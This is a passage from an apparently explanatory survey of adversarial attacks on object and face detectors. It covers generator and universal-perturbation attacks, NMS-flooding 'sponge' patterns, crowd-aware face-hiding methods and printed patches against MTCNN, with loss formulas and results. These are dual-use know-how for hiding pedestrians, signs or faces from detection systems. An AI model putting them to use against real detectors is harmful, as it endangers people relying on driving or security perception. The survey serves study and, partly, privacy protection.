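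With the same budget and number of iterations as AFOG, dispersion reduced DETR with ResNet-50 from 42.1 to 0.97 mAP, and re-ranking reduced DINO with Swin-L from 56.8 to 1.44. Two other versions reduced DETR to 2.58 by shuffling the logits and to 2.48 by moving the peak to the least relevant position. The choice of target mattered more for DINO, where each position reads from only a few sampled locations. Dispersion reduced DINO to 4.73 and shuffling reduced it to 9.22. When Jayasundara and colleagues applied the loss to the weights after softmax instead of the logits, dispersion reduced DETR only to 7.96, because softmax weakens the gradients on their way back to the image.

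Jayasundara and colleagues describe their attack as the new state of the art, based on a comparison with the general version of AFOG that leaves out AFOG-V. They took the AFOG figures from its paper without rerunning it. On the two DETR models they tested, the attention attack beats both versions by a wide margin. On all six DINO models, dispersion was weaker than AFOG-V, leaving an mAP of 4.73 against 2.4 for Swin-L and 11.56 against 4.1 for EVA. Re-ranking beat AFOG-V on Swin-L, the only DINO model for which they report it. The plain vanishing loss thus remains competitive with an attack designed around the transformer's attention when the goal is to make the detector miss objects.

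## Can one perturbation or one generator serve many images?

DAG, RAP, TOG and AFOG all run a new optimisation for every image. AFOG takes between 1.5 and 54 seconds per image, depending on the detector, while a video camera running at 25 frames per second delivers a new frame every 40 milliseconds. An attacker can avoid this delay by optimising beforehand. One way is to train a second neural network, called a generator, that takes an image and returns an altered copy in a single pass. Another is to compute one universal perturbation and add it to every image.

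### A generator that attacks in one pass

Wei, Liang and colleagues (2018), in *Transferable Adversarial Attacks for Image and Video Object Detection*, trained a generator they call UEA, short for Unified and Efficient Adversary. It is part of a generative adversarial network, a pair of networks that train against each other. The generator G turns a clean image I into an altered image G(I), and a discriminator D estimates the probability that an image it receives is clean. The generator's full loss has four terms:

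$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{GAN}} + 0.05\,\mathcal{L}_{2} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{class}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{feature}}$$

The first two terms keep the altered image realistic:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GAN}} = \mathbb{E}_I[\log D(I)] + \mathbb{E}_I[\log(1 - D(G(I)))], \qquad \mathcal{L}_2 = \mathbb{E}_I\,\lVert I - G(I)\rVert_2$$

The discriminator is trained to raise the first expression and the generator to lower it, which the generator can do only by producing images that the discriminator classifies as clean. The second expression penalises the overall size of the change. Neither sets a hard limit on that size, so UEA has no perturbation budget ε to compare with those of other attacks.

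The class loss is DAG's misclassification loss, applied to proposals with a score of at least 0.7. The feature loss acts earlier, inside the backbone:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{feature}} = \mathbb{E}_I\left[\sum_m w_m \left\lVert A_m \odot (X_m - R_m)\right\rVert_2\right]$$

Here Xₘ is the feature map at layer m, Rₘ is an array of random numbers that stays fixed during training, and wₘ is a small weight. Lowering this loss replaces meaningful features with noise. Wei and colleagues applied the loss to two middle layers of VGG-16.

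The array Aₘ concentrates the damage on objects. For each pixel, UEA adds up the scores of the proposals that cover it and divides by 300, the total number of proposals. If 30 proposals with scores of 0.9 cover a pixel on a pedestrian, its weight is 27/300, or 0.09. A sky pixel covered by two proposals with scores of 0.1 gets a weight of about 0.0007, so disturbing the features there barely affects the generator's loss.

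Wei and colleagues trained UEA on the 5,011 training images of PASCAL VOC 2007, using Faster R-CNN as the surrogate. They compared it with DAG on the 4,952 test images, counting a detection as correct at an IoU above 0.5.

| Attack | Faster R-CNN mAP (%) | SSD300 mAP (%) | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 68 | |
| DAG | 5 | 64 | 9.3 s |
| UEA | 5 | 20 | 0.01 s |

On Faster R-CNN, the generator matched DAG, with a relative drop of 93%, and ran about 930 times faster. The speedup excludes training time, but an attacker needs to train the generator only once. The trained generator does not need to run a detector.

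On SSD300, a one-stage detector, DAG caused a relative drop of 6% and UEA one of 71%. Wei and colleagues traced this difference to the feature loss by removing it. With the class loss alone, UEA still worked well on Faster R-CNN but had only a limited effect on SSD300. They did not report a version with the feature loss alone, so it is unclear how much the class loss contributes once the features are corrupted. Both detectors also use a VGG-16 backbone. Chow and colleagues expect UEA's images to work on other detectors that share the surrogate's backbone, which is a narrower claim than transfer to detectors in general.

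The feature loss may also make UEA better than DAG at hiding objects, though the evidence is only five example images. Faster R-CNN found nothing in any of the five after UEA perturbed them, while after DAG perturbed them it found nothing in two and gave wrong labels in three. Wei and colleagues attribute UEA's result to the region proposal network failing to produce usable proposals from the corrupted features.

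The paper also tests UEA on video, running both detectors on every frame of the ImageNet VID test set. Faster R-CNN's mAP fell from 43% to 3% and SSD300's from 50% to 6%. The paper lists a time of 0.3 seconds for this experiment, thirty times the figure for still images, and doesn't explain the difference. If 0.3 seconds is the time per frame, UEA would be too slow for a live camera, though it could still alter recorded video.

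### One pattern for every image

A universal perturbation v has to lower the attacker's loss on average over all the images it might meet:

$$\min_{v}\ \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\mathcal{L}(x + v)\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert v \rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

The distribution 𝒟 stands for the images the attacker expects, such as frames from a dashboard camera. In practice the attacker replaces the expectation with an average over a set of training images.

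The idea of using one perturbation for many images came from attacks on image classifiers. The original procedure, as described in the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), adds the current pattern to a training image and runs an ordinary attack to find the further change required to fool the classifier. It adds that change to the pattern, reduces the pattern to within a size limit, and moves on to the next image. According to *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), such patterns changed the label of about 80% or more of images, with a norm at most 4% of the image's norm.

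A fixed pattern can never have a lower average loss than the best perturbation for each image separately, given the same budget:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\min_{\delta}\ \mathcal{L}(x + \delta)\right] \;\le\; \min_{v}\ \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\mathcal{L}(x + v)\right]$$

In the invented PGD example, a perturbation of two levels lowered the pedestrian's logit by 2.25 because every change had the right sign for that photograph. Suppose a fixed pattern has the right sign for only 60% of the values in a new photograph and the wrong sign for the other 40%. The net effect is then a fifth as large, so the logit falls by 0.45 and the score drops from 0.90 to 0.85. Even at the full budget of eight levels, the score would be 0.60, still above a detection threshold of 0.5.

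Universal patterns that work seem to act as strong inputs themselves. *Understanding Adversarial Examples From the Mutual Influence of Images*, a 2020 paper on classifiers, compared the class scores for a perturbed image with the scores for the pattern alone and for the clean image alone. The perturbed image's scores correlated strongly with the pattern's and only weakly with the clean image's.

### Universal Dense Object Suppression and its blind degree

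Li, Zhang and Huang (2021), in *Universal adversarial perturbations against object detection*, applied the image-by-image procedure to detectors. Their algorithm, Universal Dense Object Suppression (U-DOS), looks for a pattern that leaves the detector with nothing to report on most of the training images. Teli and Oh (2021), in *Resilience of Autonomous Vehicle Object Category Detection to Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, used a slightly simplified version. For each image Iᵢ, it finds the addition u to the current pattern v that minimises

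$$\sum_{r} P(r \mid I_i + v + u) + \lVert v + u \rVert$$

where r runs over the detections in the perturbed image and P is the probability of each detection's most likely class. The second term keeps the pattern small. The original loss also raised the probability of "background", but Teli and Oh dropped that part because some detectors have no background class.

U-DOS comes with two measures of success. With nᵢ as the number of detections in image i whose confidence exceeds a threshold θ, the image-level and instance-level blind degrees over N images are

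$$B_{\text{img}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[n_i \ge 1], \qquad B_{\text{ins}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} n_i$$

The image-level blind degree is the share of images in which the detector still finds something, and the instance-level blind degree is the average number of detections per image. Despite the name, a lower value means the detector is blinder. If a detector finds 3, 1, 2 and 4 objects in four clean images and 2, 0, 0 and 1 after the attack, the image-level degree falls from 1.0 to 0.5 and the instance-level degree from 2.5 to 0.75.

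Neither measure needs labelled boxes, and unlike mAP, both respond to missing detections at a stated threshold. However, they do not measure whether a detection is correct. A pattern that hid every real object but created one false box in each image would have an image-level degree of 1.0, the value that indicates no effect.

Teli and Oh attacked five COCO classes separately on a Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-50 backbone, counting detections with confidence above 0.7. They kept only images in which the detector had found the class before the attack, so that its ordinary mistakes would not count as successes. People were the hardest to hide as the allowed perturbation grew, followed by cars, traffic lights, trucks and stop signs. For every class except people, a single pattern hid the class in most images at a size that Teli and Oh describe as imperceptible.

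The lower part of this ranking is unstable. When Teli and Oh varied the number of optimisation rounds instead of the size of the perturbation, stop signs moved from last place to second on the image-level measure. People ranked first in every version, possibly because the detector was trained on so many examples of them. COCO has 64,115 training samples for people and 1,734 for stop signs, and the order of the five classes by sample count almost matches their order by resilience. Teli and Oh did not test this explanation. They also took their images from COCO's training set, which the detector was trained on, and do not describe any separate images for testing the finished pattern.

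*G-UAP* (2019) attacks the first stage of two-stage detectors. Its pattern makes the region proposal network classify objects as background, much as RAP does for a single image. The attacker therefore need not choose a wrong label for each proposal or know how many objects an image contains. The paper reports that the method worked on three detectors and two datasets, and that the patterns transferred between detectors.

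An adversarial patch can also be universal. It covers only a small region but can change the pixels there by any amount. *Suppress with a Patch* (2022) used PGD to compute one patch for a whole dataset, with a loss that lowers objectness scores. The patch was compared with a comparable plain white one, to avoid counting detections lost only because the patch covered the object. In controlled conditions, it suppressed all detections in most cases. The success rate was 56.1% when the patch was placed at random. Varying its position more during training made it less sensitive to placement.

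### Flooding NMS with false boxes

Some attacks fill the output with boxes instead of emptying it. Wang, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Daedalus*, did this by exploiting the rule that NMS deletes only boxes that overlap a better one. Two boxes of 100 by 100 pixels whose centres lie 20 pixels apart have an IoU of 0.67, so NMS with a limit of 0.5 deletes one of them. If an attack shrinks both to 10 by 10 pixels without moving their centres, they no longer touch and NMS keeps both. The loss that worked best for Wang and colleagues is

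$$f_3 = \mathbb{E}_i\left[(s_i - 1)^2 + \left(\frac{w_i h_i}{W H}\right)^2\right]$$

where sᵢ is the confidence of box i, wᵢ and hᵢ are its width and height, and W and H are those of the image. Lowering the loss pushes every confidence towards 1 and every box towards zero area. YOLOv3 produces 10,647 candidate boxes for an image of 416 by 416 pixels, so there are plenty to release.

On small samples of COCO images, at least 90% of the resulting detections were false, and up to 99.9% in the strongest attacks. YOLOv3's mAP, which was between 45% and 59% depending on the evaluation settings, fell to between 0% and 17.8%. Wang and colleagues call some of their results universal, meaning that an altered image works on several detectors. Each image still needed its own optimisation, which took about 22 minutes.

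Shapira, Zolfi and colleagues (2022), in *Phantom Sponges*, computed a single flooding pattern for all images. Their aim was to slow the detector down while it continued to find the real objects, so that the attack might go unnoticed for longer. The loss is an expectation over images of three terms:

$$\min_{v}\ \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\lambda_1\,\ell_{\text{max objects}} + \lambda_2\,\ell_{\text{box area}} + \lambda_3\,\ell_{\text{IoU}}\right]$$

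The first term raises the scores of candidates below the confidence threshold, and the second shrinks the boxes that pass it. The third rewards overlap between the final boxes on the clean image and those on the perturbed one. The weights λ₁ and λ₃ add up to 1, so putting more weight on flooding leaves less for protecting the original detections.

Shapira and colleagues trained each pattern on 1,500 images and tested it on 500 others from the same dataset. The detector was a small YOLOv5 with a confidence threshold of 0.25. On clean images, between 40 and 80 boxes reached NMS, which took about 2 milliseconds.

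| Dataset | Original detections protected? | Boxes reaching NMS | NMS time | Original objects still found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berkeley DeepDrive | Yes | 9,000 | 13 ms | 77% |
| Mapillary traffic signs | Yes | 8,700 | 12.1 ms | 78.1% |
| PASCAL VOC | Yes | 3,000 | 5.4 ms | 72% |
| Berkeley DeepDrive | No | 19,200 | 37.1 ms | 18% |
| Mapillary traffic signs | No | 19,400 | 37 ms | 10% |
| PASCAL VOC | No | 18,200 | 32.6 ms | 3.7% |

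The unprotected patterns also had a larger L2 budget (the square root of the sum of the squared changes), 70 instead of 30. If pixel values ranged from 0 to 1 and the images were 640 pixels square, the usual input size for YOLOv5, a norm of 70 means a typical change of about 16/255 per value, twice the common L∞ budget of 8/255.

The paper's two headline results come from different patterns. The pattern that kept 77% of the objects increased total processing time by 45%. An unprotected pattern cut the frame rate from about 40 to 16 per second but kept only 18% of the objects on the Berkeley images. Shapira and colleagues also overstate the danger when they call the worst-case running time of NMS factorial. If no boxes overlap, NMS compares every pair once, so the work grows with the square of the number of boxes. A detection transformer such as DETR has no NMS step to overload and never returns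 more than 100 boxes.

The unprotected pattern computed on YOLOv5 also hid most objects from YOLOv3 and YOLOv4, which found only 10% and 5% of the original objects. The pattern was meant to flood NMS with boxes, but only 10 boxes reached NMS on YOLOv3 and 5 on YOLOv4, so Shapira and colleagues count this as a failure to transfer. Ordinary image damage may explain some of the missed objects, since random patterns with the same budgets also shortened NMS time on YOLOv5.

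### Why false boxes need not lower mAP

Phantom Sponges can add thousands of false boxes and still leave mAP fairly high, because mAP depends on the order of the scores. The flooding term acts only on candidates below the confidence threshold of 0.25, so most phantom boxes should score just above it, lower than a typical real detection. Suppose a detector finds ten cars with scores above 0.6, and a pattern adds 1,000 phantom cars with scores of 0.26. Every real car ranks above every phantom, so precision is 1.0 at each level of recall and average precision does not change. The attacker also chooses a single class for all the phantoms, so they cannot lower the average precision of any other class. mAP falls because the detector loses real objects, 23% of them with the protected pattern on the Berkeley images.

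Daedalus has the opposite effect on the ranking of boxes, because its loss pushes the confidence of false boxes towards 1. If the 1,000 false cars ranked above the ten real ones, precision would be about 0.1% at the first real car and 1% at the tenth, so average precision would be close to zero even though the detector had found all ten. Measured by mAP, Daedalus would therefore appear much stronger than Phantom Sponges, although both make the detector output many false boxes.

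### How much the training images matter

A pattern that protects the original detections has to put its phantoms where real objects seldom appear. Shapira and colleagues found that, in driving images, the pattern added phantoms at the sides and not in the centre. The photographs in PASCAL VOC have no common layout, and the protected pattern passed only a third as many boxes to NMS on them as on the Berkeley images. Without protection, the number of boxes was almost the same on both datasets. The target images also don't have to come from the same dataset as the training images. The pattern that slowed video to 16 frames per second was trained on the Berkeley images, but the video came from LISA, a separate collection of driving clips.

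An attacker may not need photographs to make a universal perturbation. *Data-Free Universal Adversarial Perturbation and Black-Box Attack* (2021) computed universal patterns from artificial images designed to mimic the properties of natural ones. It also found that simple repeated patterns, such as stripes or a checkerboard, were a strong attack on classifiers without any optimisation, and reported that the same attack worked on object detectors. Such patterns contain no information about where objects usually appear, so they offer no obvious way to hide only some of the objects in an image.

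## What is different about face detectors?

Much of the research on attacking face detectors presents the attack as protection against someone who collects images of faces in bulk. The attacker is the person in the photograph, or a website acting for that person. Wenger, Shan and colleagues (2021), in *SoK*, survey these tools and trace interest in them partly to reports that companies had copied billions of photographs from social media without consent. *Adversarial Attacks for Good* (2026) is a more recent survey of protective uses of adversarial perturbations.

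People who want to protect their photographs rarely know which detector a collector uses, so they need a perturbation that works in the black-box setting and still leaves the photographs looking good to friends. They also need a very high success rate, because a few good detections are enough to start building a model of someone's face, as Wilber, Shmatikov and Belongie (2016) point out in *Can we still avoid automatic face detection?* For example, an attack that hides a person in 95% of 200 photographs still leaves ten in which the detector finds them.

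### Preventing detection and preventing recognition

A facial recognition system has to find a face before it can recognise anyone. The detector locates each face and the system crops it out. A second network, the feature extractor, turns the crop into a list of numbers that should be similar for two photographs of the same person. The system then compares these numbers with those of known people and reports the closest match if it is close enough.

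An attack on detection aims to leave the system with no face crop, while an attack on recognition leaves the face detected but changes the numbers the system computes from it, so that the system matches the face to a stranger or to nobody. Wilber and colleagues studied detection because a system can get no information from a face it never finds, and because a photograph in which it finds no faces attracts no attention. If a social network finds a face but cannot recognise it, it may ask the uploader's friends for the name.

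Success at one goal is little evidence of success at the other. For instance, *Personalized Face Privacy Protection From a Single Image* (2026) compares protection methods on six recognition networks, and a method could score well there while a detector still found every face. The detector still affects a recognition attack, because it determines how the face is cropped. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition* (2025) varied the detector used by both the attack and the recognition system. One attack that used a YOLO detector for cropping fooled the recognition system every time when the system also used YOLO, but only 70% of the time when the system used the detector from the OpenCV software library. With five other detectors, the rate was between 94% and 100%.

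### One class, many small faces

A face detector has only one class, so DAG's shuffled list of wrong classes would contain only "background". The attacker can still hide real faces, shift their boxes or create false detections.

Size and crowding make hiding harder. WIDER FACE, a widely used benchmark, has 393,703 labelled faces in 32,203 images, or about twelve per image, and photographs of events such as parades contain far more. Yang, Wiliem and colleagues (2017), in *Using LIP to Gloss Over Faces in Single-Stage Face Detection Networks*, attacked HR, a one-stage detector built to find tiny faces. HR examines the image at several sizes and has 25 classifiers, each for a different scale of face. Several of them may respond to the same face, and the attacker has to silence them all. The loss therefore adds up over every candidate i and every classifier j:

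$$\mathcal{L}(\delta) = \sum_{i}\sum_{j=1}^{25} \ell_j(x+\delta,\ i,\ \text{no face})$$

where ℓⱼ is the ordinary training loss of classifier j with "no face" as the correct answer. Yang and colleagues lowered it with an iterative gradient-sign method, which is PGD without the random start. They took up to 40 steps of one level each within a budget of 20/255, two and a half times the common 8/255. They also computed a separate perturbation for each resized copy of the image. Someone who can only upload the original photograph would not have that option, so their results are optimistic even for a white-box attack.

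### How one face spoils its neighbour's perturbation

The attack worked on a single face but was much less effective on groups. Yang and colleagues took 50 faces, shrank each to 30 by 30 pixels and pasted copies of it in a grid on a blank image. The attack success rate, the share of previously detected faces that disappear, was 100% for one face, 34% for 16 faces placed 40 pixels apart, and 18.3% for 81 faces at the same spacing.

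Yang and colleagues blame the receptive field, which extends beyond the face. Pixels near its centre influence the face's score most, and the influence fades outwards roughly like a bell curve. The effective receptive field is the area that accounts for 90% of this influence. For small faces, they set it to a square of 80 by 80 pixels, about seven times the area of a 30-pixel face. The remaining 10% comes from pixels further out, including some in the squares of neighbouring faces.

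Suppose two faces, A and B, are side by side with their centres 90 pixels apart, so their 80-pixel squares do not overlap. Raising one pixel value near the edge of A's square, on the side facing B, raises A's logit by 3 units and lowers B's by 2 (these numbers are invented). The attacker would have to lower the value to hide A but raise it to hide B. As in the earlier PGD example, the loss weights each face by its current score.

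| Score of A | Score of B | Pull downwards from A | Pull upwards from B | Ordinary attack | With separate gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.7 | 1.8 | Lowers the value | Lowers the value |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.5 | 1.8 | Raises the value | Lowers the value |

At first, A's pull is stronger, and the pixel moves in the direction that helps hide A. Once A's score has dropped to 0.5, B's pull is slightly stronger. The sign function ignores how small the difference is, so the pixel takes a full step in the wrong direction for A, and A's score starts to recover. In a crowd, many neighbours interfere with A's square in this way at once.

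The sign function may also explain why spreading the faces out hardly helped the attack. With 16 faces, increasing the distance between them from 40 to 160 pixels raised the success rate only from 34% to 38.9%. The success rate of DeepFool, an attack that keeps the relative sizes of the gradient values, rose from 67.5% at 40 pixels to 99.7% at 80.

### Localized Instance Perturbation

The remedy, Localized Instance Perturbation (LIP), computes a gradient for each face separately and sets it to zero outside that face's square:

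$$\delta \leftarrow \mathrm{clip}_\varepsilon\left[\delta - \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\sum_{n} C_n \odot \nabla_\delta \mathcal{L}_n\right)\right]$$

Here 𝓛ₙ is the loss for face n, and Cₙ is a mask that is 1 inside that face's square and 0 elsewhere. In the example, B's gradient no longer reaches the pixel in A's square, so the value keeps falling. The detector still has to process the whole image, because a gradient computed on a cropped square would lack the context around the face.

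LIP has two limits that follow from the formula. Where two squares overlap, both gradients add up, so faces that nearly touch can still interfere. The attack also needs one backward pass per face in every round, or 81 for the largest grid. Yang and colleagues therefore tested a version that needs less computation, which computes a single gradient for all the faces and then applies the masks. The table gives attack success rates. The WIDER FACE rows come from 1,000 validation images, with the faces grouped by how hard they are to detect.

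| Images | Ordinary attack | Masks only | LIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid of 81 faces | 18.3% | 51% | Over 90% |
| FDDB | 53.9% | 94.9% | 93.8% |
| WIDER FACE, easy | 50.0% | 67.4% | 71.3% |
| WIDER FACE, medium | 44.1% | 61.7% | 65.7% |
| WIDER FACE, hard | 40.6% | 62.1% | 65.6% |

The middle column complicates the explanation. The version that needs less computation still mixes the faces' gradients inside every square, yet it did slightly better than LIP on FDDB, a benchmark with fewer than two faces per image. Nearly all of the gain on FDDB must therefore come from leaving the rest of the image unchanged. Separating the gradients made a large difference only in the artificial grid, while on WIDER FACE the difference was about four percentage points.

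According to the paper's abstract, LIP often outperforms existing methods by a factor of 2 to 10, but on real photographs the factor was between 1.2 and 1.8, depending on the version and dataset. HR still detected 26.6% of the hard faces after the attack, down from 77.3%, which is a high rate for a method meant to protect people in a crowd.

The LIP column shows a version of the attack that targets only the most confident candidate on each face. A version that targets all candidates did about equally well, even though a single surviving candidate is enough to keep a face detected. Targeting only the top candidate probably works because the attack reselects it in each round, and because candidates on the same face share most of their pixels.

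### A generator for single faces

Crowding is no obstacle when each photograph shows one large face. Bose and Aarabi (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Face Detectors using Neural Net based Constrained Optimization*, trained a generator on such images, using a Faster R-CNN face detector with a VGG-16 backbone as the target. The detector's weights stay fixed while the generator learns to lower

$$\lVert x - x' \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_{i} \max\left(Z_i^{\text{face}} - Z_i^{\text{background}},\ 0\right)$$

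where x′ is the altered image and Z is the score of a class for proposal i before conversion to a probability. Each proposal stops contributing as soon as "background" overtakes "face", so the generator wastes no effort on faces it has already hidden. (The paper prints the two scores in the opposite order, which would penalise success. Its text describes the version above.)

The constant λ, rather than a fixed perturbation budget, controls the trade-off between keeping the image changes small and suppressing detections. Bose and Aarabi found that a λ of 0.0001 left the images almost unchanged and the faces detected, while a λ of 10 made the changes easy to see.

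Bose and Aarabi tested the generator on the cropped 300-W dataset, which has 600 images with one face each. At a confidence threshold of 0.7, the detector found 597 faces in the clean images and 3 in the altered ones. At 0.5, it found 599 and 8. These counts measure vanishing directly. Altering 1,000 images took 1.2 seconds. They did not test the images on any other detector, so their result doesn't show whether the generator would protect a photograph from an unknown detector.

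### Spoiling the training data for face swaps

Li, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Hiding Faces in Plain Sight*, wanted to protect people from fake videos. A face-swapping program typically learns from thousands of pictures of its victim's face, which a face detector crops from photographs and videos online. If the detector returns few faces and many crops of walls and sleeves, someone has to sort them by hand.

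Their attack therefore hides real faces and invents false ones at the same time:

$$\max_{\delta}\ \sum_{i \in T} \log(1 - q_i) + \sum_{i \in F} \log q_i$$

T contains the candidates whose IoU with a real face is at least 0.3, F contains the most confident of the others, and qᵢ is the score of candidate i on the perturbed image. (The printed formula uses T in both sums, but it is clear from the text that the second should cover false detections.) The attack runs for up to 200 rounds and reruns the detector after each one to get new candidates. The budget is a mean squared change of 0.00005. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a typical value changes by about 1.8 levels out of 255.

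Li and colleagues scored the results with a measure they call data utility quality (DUQ):

$$\text{DUQ} = \frac{\text{true detections} - \text{false detections}}{\text{real faces}}$$

A perfect detector scores 1, and a detector that reports nothing scores 0. Hiding faces can push the score slightly below 0 if the detector already reported false faces on the clean images. A clean score of 0.81, for instance, allows at most 19 false detections per 100 real faces, so a score below −0.19 after the attack means the attack created new ones. Detections with a DUQ of −4.89 would ruin a training set, but the score doesn't show whether the attack hid any faces, because the detector could have missed all of 100 real faces and reported 489 false ones, or found all 100 and reported 589 false ones.

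The main test used 909 images from WIDER FACE. Li and colleagues left out faces that were small, heavily covered or at unusual angles, because such faces aren't useful for face-swapping. The test therefore excludes the crowded scenes where the ordinary attack on HR failed.

| Setting | Surrogate | Victim | Clean DUQ | Attacked DUQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | Faster R-CNN, VGG-16 | The same model | 0.81 | −4.89 |
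| White-box | Faster R-CNN, ResNet-101 | The same model | 0.82 | −7.98 |
| Grey-box | Faster R-CNN, VGG-16 | Same design, more training data | 0.84 | −2.11 |
| Grey-box | Faster R-CNN, ResNet-101 | Same design, more training data | 0.91 | −1.85 |
| Black-box | Four detectors together | Faster R-CNN, ResNet-50 | 0.87 | −1.72 |
| Black-box | Four detectors together | SSH, VGG-16 | 0.93 | −0.26 |
| Black-box | Four detectors together | SSH, ResNet-50 | 0.94 | −0.47 |

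For the grey-box victims, whose architecture the attacker knows, Li and colleagues added random noise to the gradient in each round so that the perturbation would depend less on the surrogate's exact weights. They did not report the same test without the noise, so its contribution is unknown.

For the black-box setting, they summed the losses of four detectors and attacked them all with one perturbation. This worked clearly better than using a single surrogate. A perturbation computed only on the VGG-16 Faster R-CNN left the other three detectors with a DUQ between 0.41 and 0.71. However, the combined perturbation was more visible. Its SSIM (structural similarity, where identical images score 1) was 0.91, compared with 0.96 to 0.98 for the white-box perturbations.

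The black-box victims were also fairly similar to the surrogates. The attack was developed without SSH, a one-stage face detector, but SSH's backbones, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, both appeared among the four surrogates. Li and colleagues chose this approach because most leading face detectors at the time used a backbone from one of these two families. A detector with a different backbone would be a harder test.

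They also rebuilt Bose and Aarabi's generator from its description. Their version lowered the VGG-16 detector's DUQ on 300-W from 0.64 to 0.06, which is about what an attack that only hides faces should achieve. It also left visible marks on the skin.

### Why a cascade is harder to attack

All these detectors are single networks, so an attacker can compute gradients from the final score back to the pixels. MTCNN, a popular face detector, instead chains three small networks. The first, P-Net, scans scaled-down copies of the image and proposes regions. NMS removes overlapping regions, and the system crops and resizes the rest for the second network, R-Net, which refines the selection. The third, O-Net, makes the final decision and marks points such as the eyes and mouth.

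The steps between the networks interrupt the gradient. O-Net's gradient can be used to change a crop, but not to stop P-Net from proposing a slightly different one. In *Real-world adversarial attack on MTCNN face detection system* (2019), Kaziakhmedov, Kireev and colleagues considered gradient-sign methods hard to apply to the whole system, and suspected that this was why nobody had published an attack on it.

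A cascade also helps the attacker, who only has to defeat one stage because a face must pass them all to be detected. Kaziakhmedov and colleagues chose P-Net, which takes windows of only 12 by 12 pixels, so a face 100 pixels wide has to shrink about eightfold to fit. If the resizing averages neighbouring pixels, each pixel that P-Net receives combines about 70 from the photograph, and a fine-grained pattern largely cancels out. A coarser pattern can survive the shrinking, but it has to work at several sizes. At the usual settings, the next smaller and larger copies of the image show the same face about 8 and 17 pixels wide. The attack therefore adds up P-Net's loss at three neighbouring scales.

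Kaziakhmedov and colleagues used this loss to compute black-and-white patches, which they printed and attached to a surgical mask or to the cheeks. They trained the patches on photographs with different head positions and lighting so that the patches would work on camera. In their videos, MTCNN missed the face much more often with the patches than without. The patches did not work well on people outside the training photographs. They are also plainly visible and have no perturbation budget, so the experiment does not show that a faint pattern could get past a cascade.

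### Tests on newer face detectors

Few published tests of faint perturbations on face detectors seem to date from 2025 or 2026, and the evidence comes from older models. The broadest recent test is *Hiding Faces in Plain Sight* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up to the 2019 paper of the same name. Its attack, FacePoison, targets the backbone's features instead of the detector's scores. It estimates each feature's importance by measuring how strongly it affects the last-layer similarity between the clean and perturbed images, then suppresses the most important features. The attack runs for ten rounds with a perturbation budget of 8/255.

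The table shows F1 scores on WIDER FACE. F1 combines precision and recall, so false boxes can lower it as well as missed faces.

| Victim | Backbone | Clean F1 (%) | White-box | Computed on RetinaFace | Computed on DSFD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RetinaFace | MobileNet | 94.0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 70.6 |
| YOLO5Face | ShuffleNet | 98.4 | 0.3 | 89.8 | 70.3 |
| PyramidBox | VGG-16 | 98.7 | 0.4 | 97.6 | 11.3 |
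| S3FD | VGG-16 | 98.0 | 3.9 | 96.4 | 9.4 |
| DSFD | VGG-16 | 98.6 | 5.0 | 98.4 | 5.0 |

With white-box access, all five detectors failed almost completely. A perturbation computed on DSFD was also very effective against the two other detectors with a VGG-16 backbone, but RetinaFace and YOLO5Face kept most of their accuracy. A perturbation computed on RetinaFace barely affected the VGG-16 detectors. Zhu and colleagues suspect that RetinaFace and YOLO5Face are too lightweight to serve as good surrogates. All the backbones are convolutional, so the test doesn't show how a transformer-based face detector would fare.

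Protecting a video requires processing every frame. When Zhu and colleagues computed a new perturbation for each frame, the average F1 across the five detectors fell to 5.5%, but each frame took 7.5 seconds. A faster version computes one perturbation and shifts it to match movement in later frames. It took 0.27 seconds per frame but left an average F1 of 34.5%, so the detectors still found many of the faces that could be used to train a face-swapping program.

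## Why do such small changes defeat detectors?

With white-box access, an attacker can reduce a detector's accuracy to almost zero while changing no pixel value by more than about 3% of its range. The two best-known explanations come from research on image classifiers. One is that a score adds up so many pixel values that tiny changes to all of them have a large total effect. The other is that networks learn faint patterns that predict the right answer but are easy to alter. Neither explanation covers features specific to detectors, such as the score threshold or the thousands of overlapping boxes.

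### How tiny changes add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, started from a linear model, which multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. For an image x, weights w and a perturbation δ, the score is

$$w^\top (x+\delta) = w^\top x + w^\top \delta$$

If no value may change by more than ε, the attacker lowers the score most by choosing δ = −ε sign(w). With n values and a mean absolute weight of m, the score falls by

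$$\varepsilon \sum_{j=1}^{n} |w_j| = \varepsilon m n$$

The limit ε applies to each value separately, so it stays the same in a larger image, while the fall in the score grows with n.

SSD300 takes images of 300 by 300 pixels, which have 270,000 values. If m is 0.001 and ε is 8/255, the score falls by 0.0314 × 0.001 × 270,000, or about 8.5. If this score is the logit of a detection with a confidence of 0.95, it drops from 2.94 to −5.5, and the confidence drops to about 0.004. Changes of the same size with random signs typically shift the score by about 0.02 and the confidence by only 0.001.

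Goodfellow and colleagues tested the idea with a single step of size ε along the sign of the gradient, which is the best possible attack on a linear model. A linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s had an error rate of 1.6% on the original images and 99% on the attacked ones, so vulnerability does not require a deep or complicated network. A deeper network that recognised all ten digits misclassified 89.4% of the attacked images. In these tests ε was a quarter of the full pixel range, eight times the common 8/255, but each image had only 784 values. If the weights had the same average size, an attack at 8/255 on the 300-pixel photograph, which has far more values, could shift the score 43 times as far.

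### What the linear model leaves out

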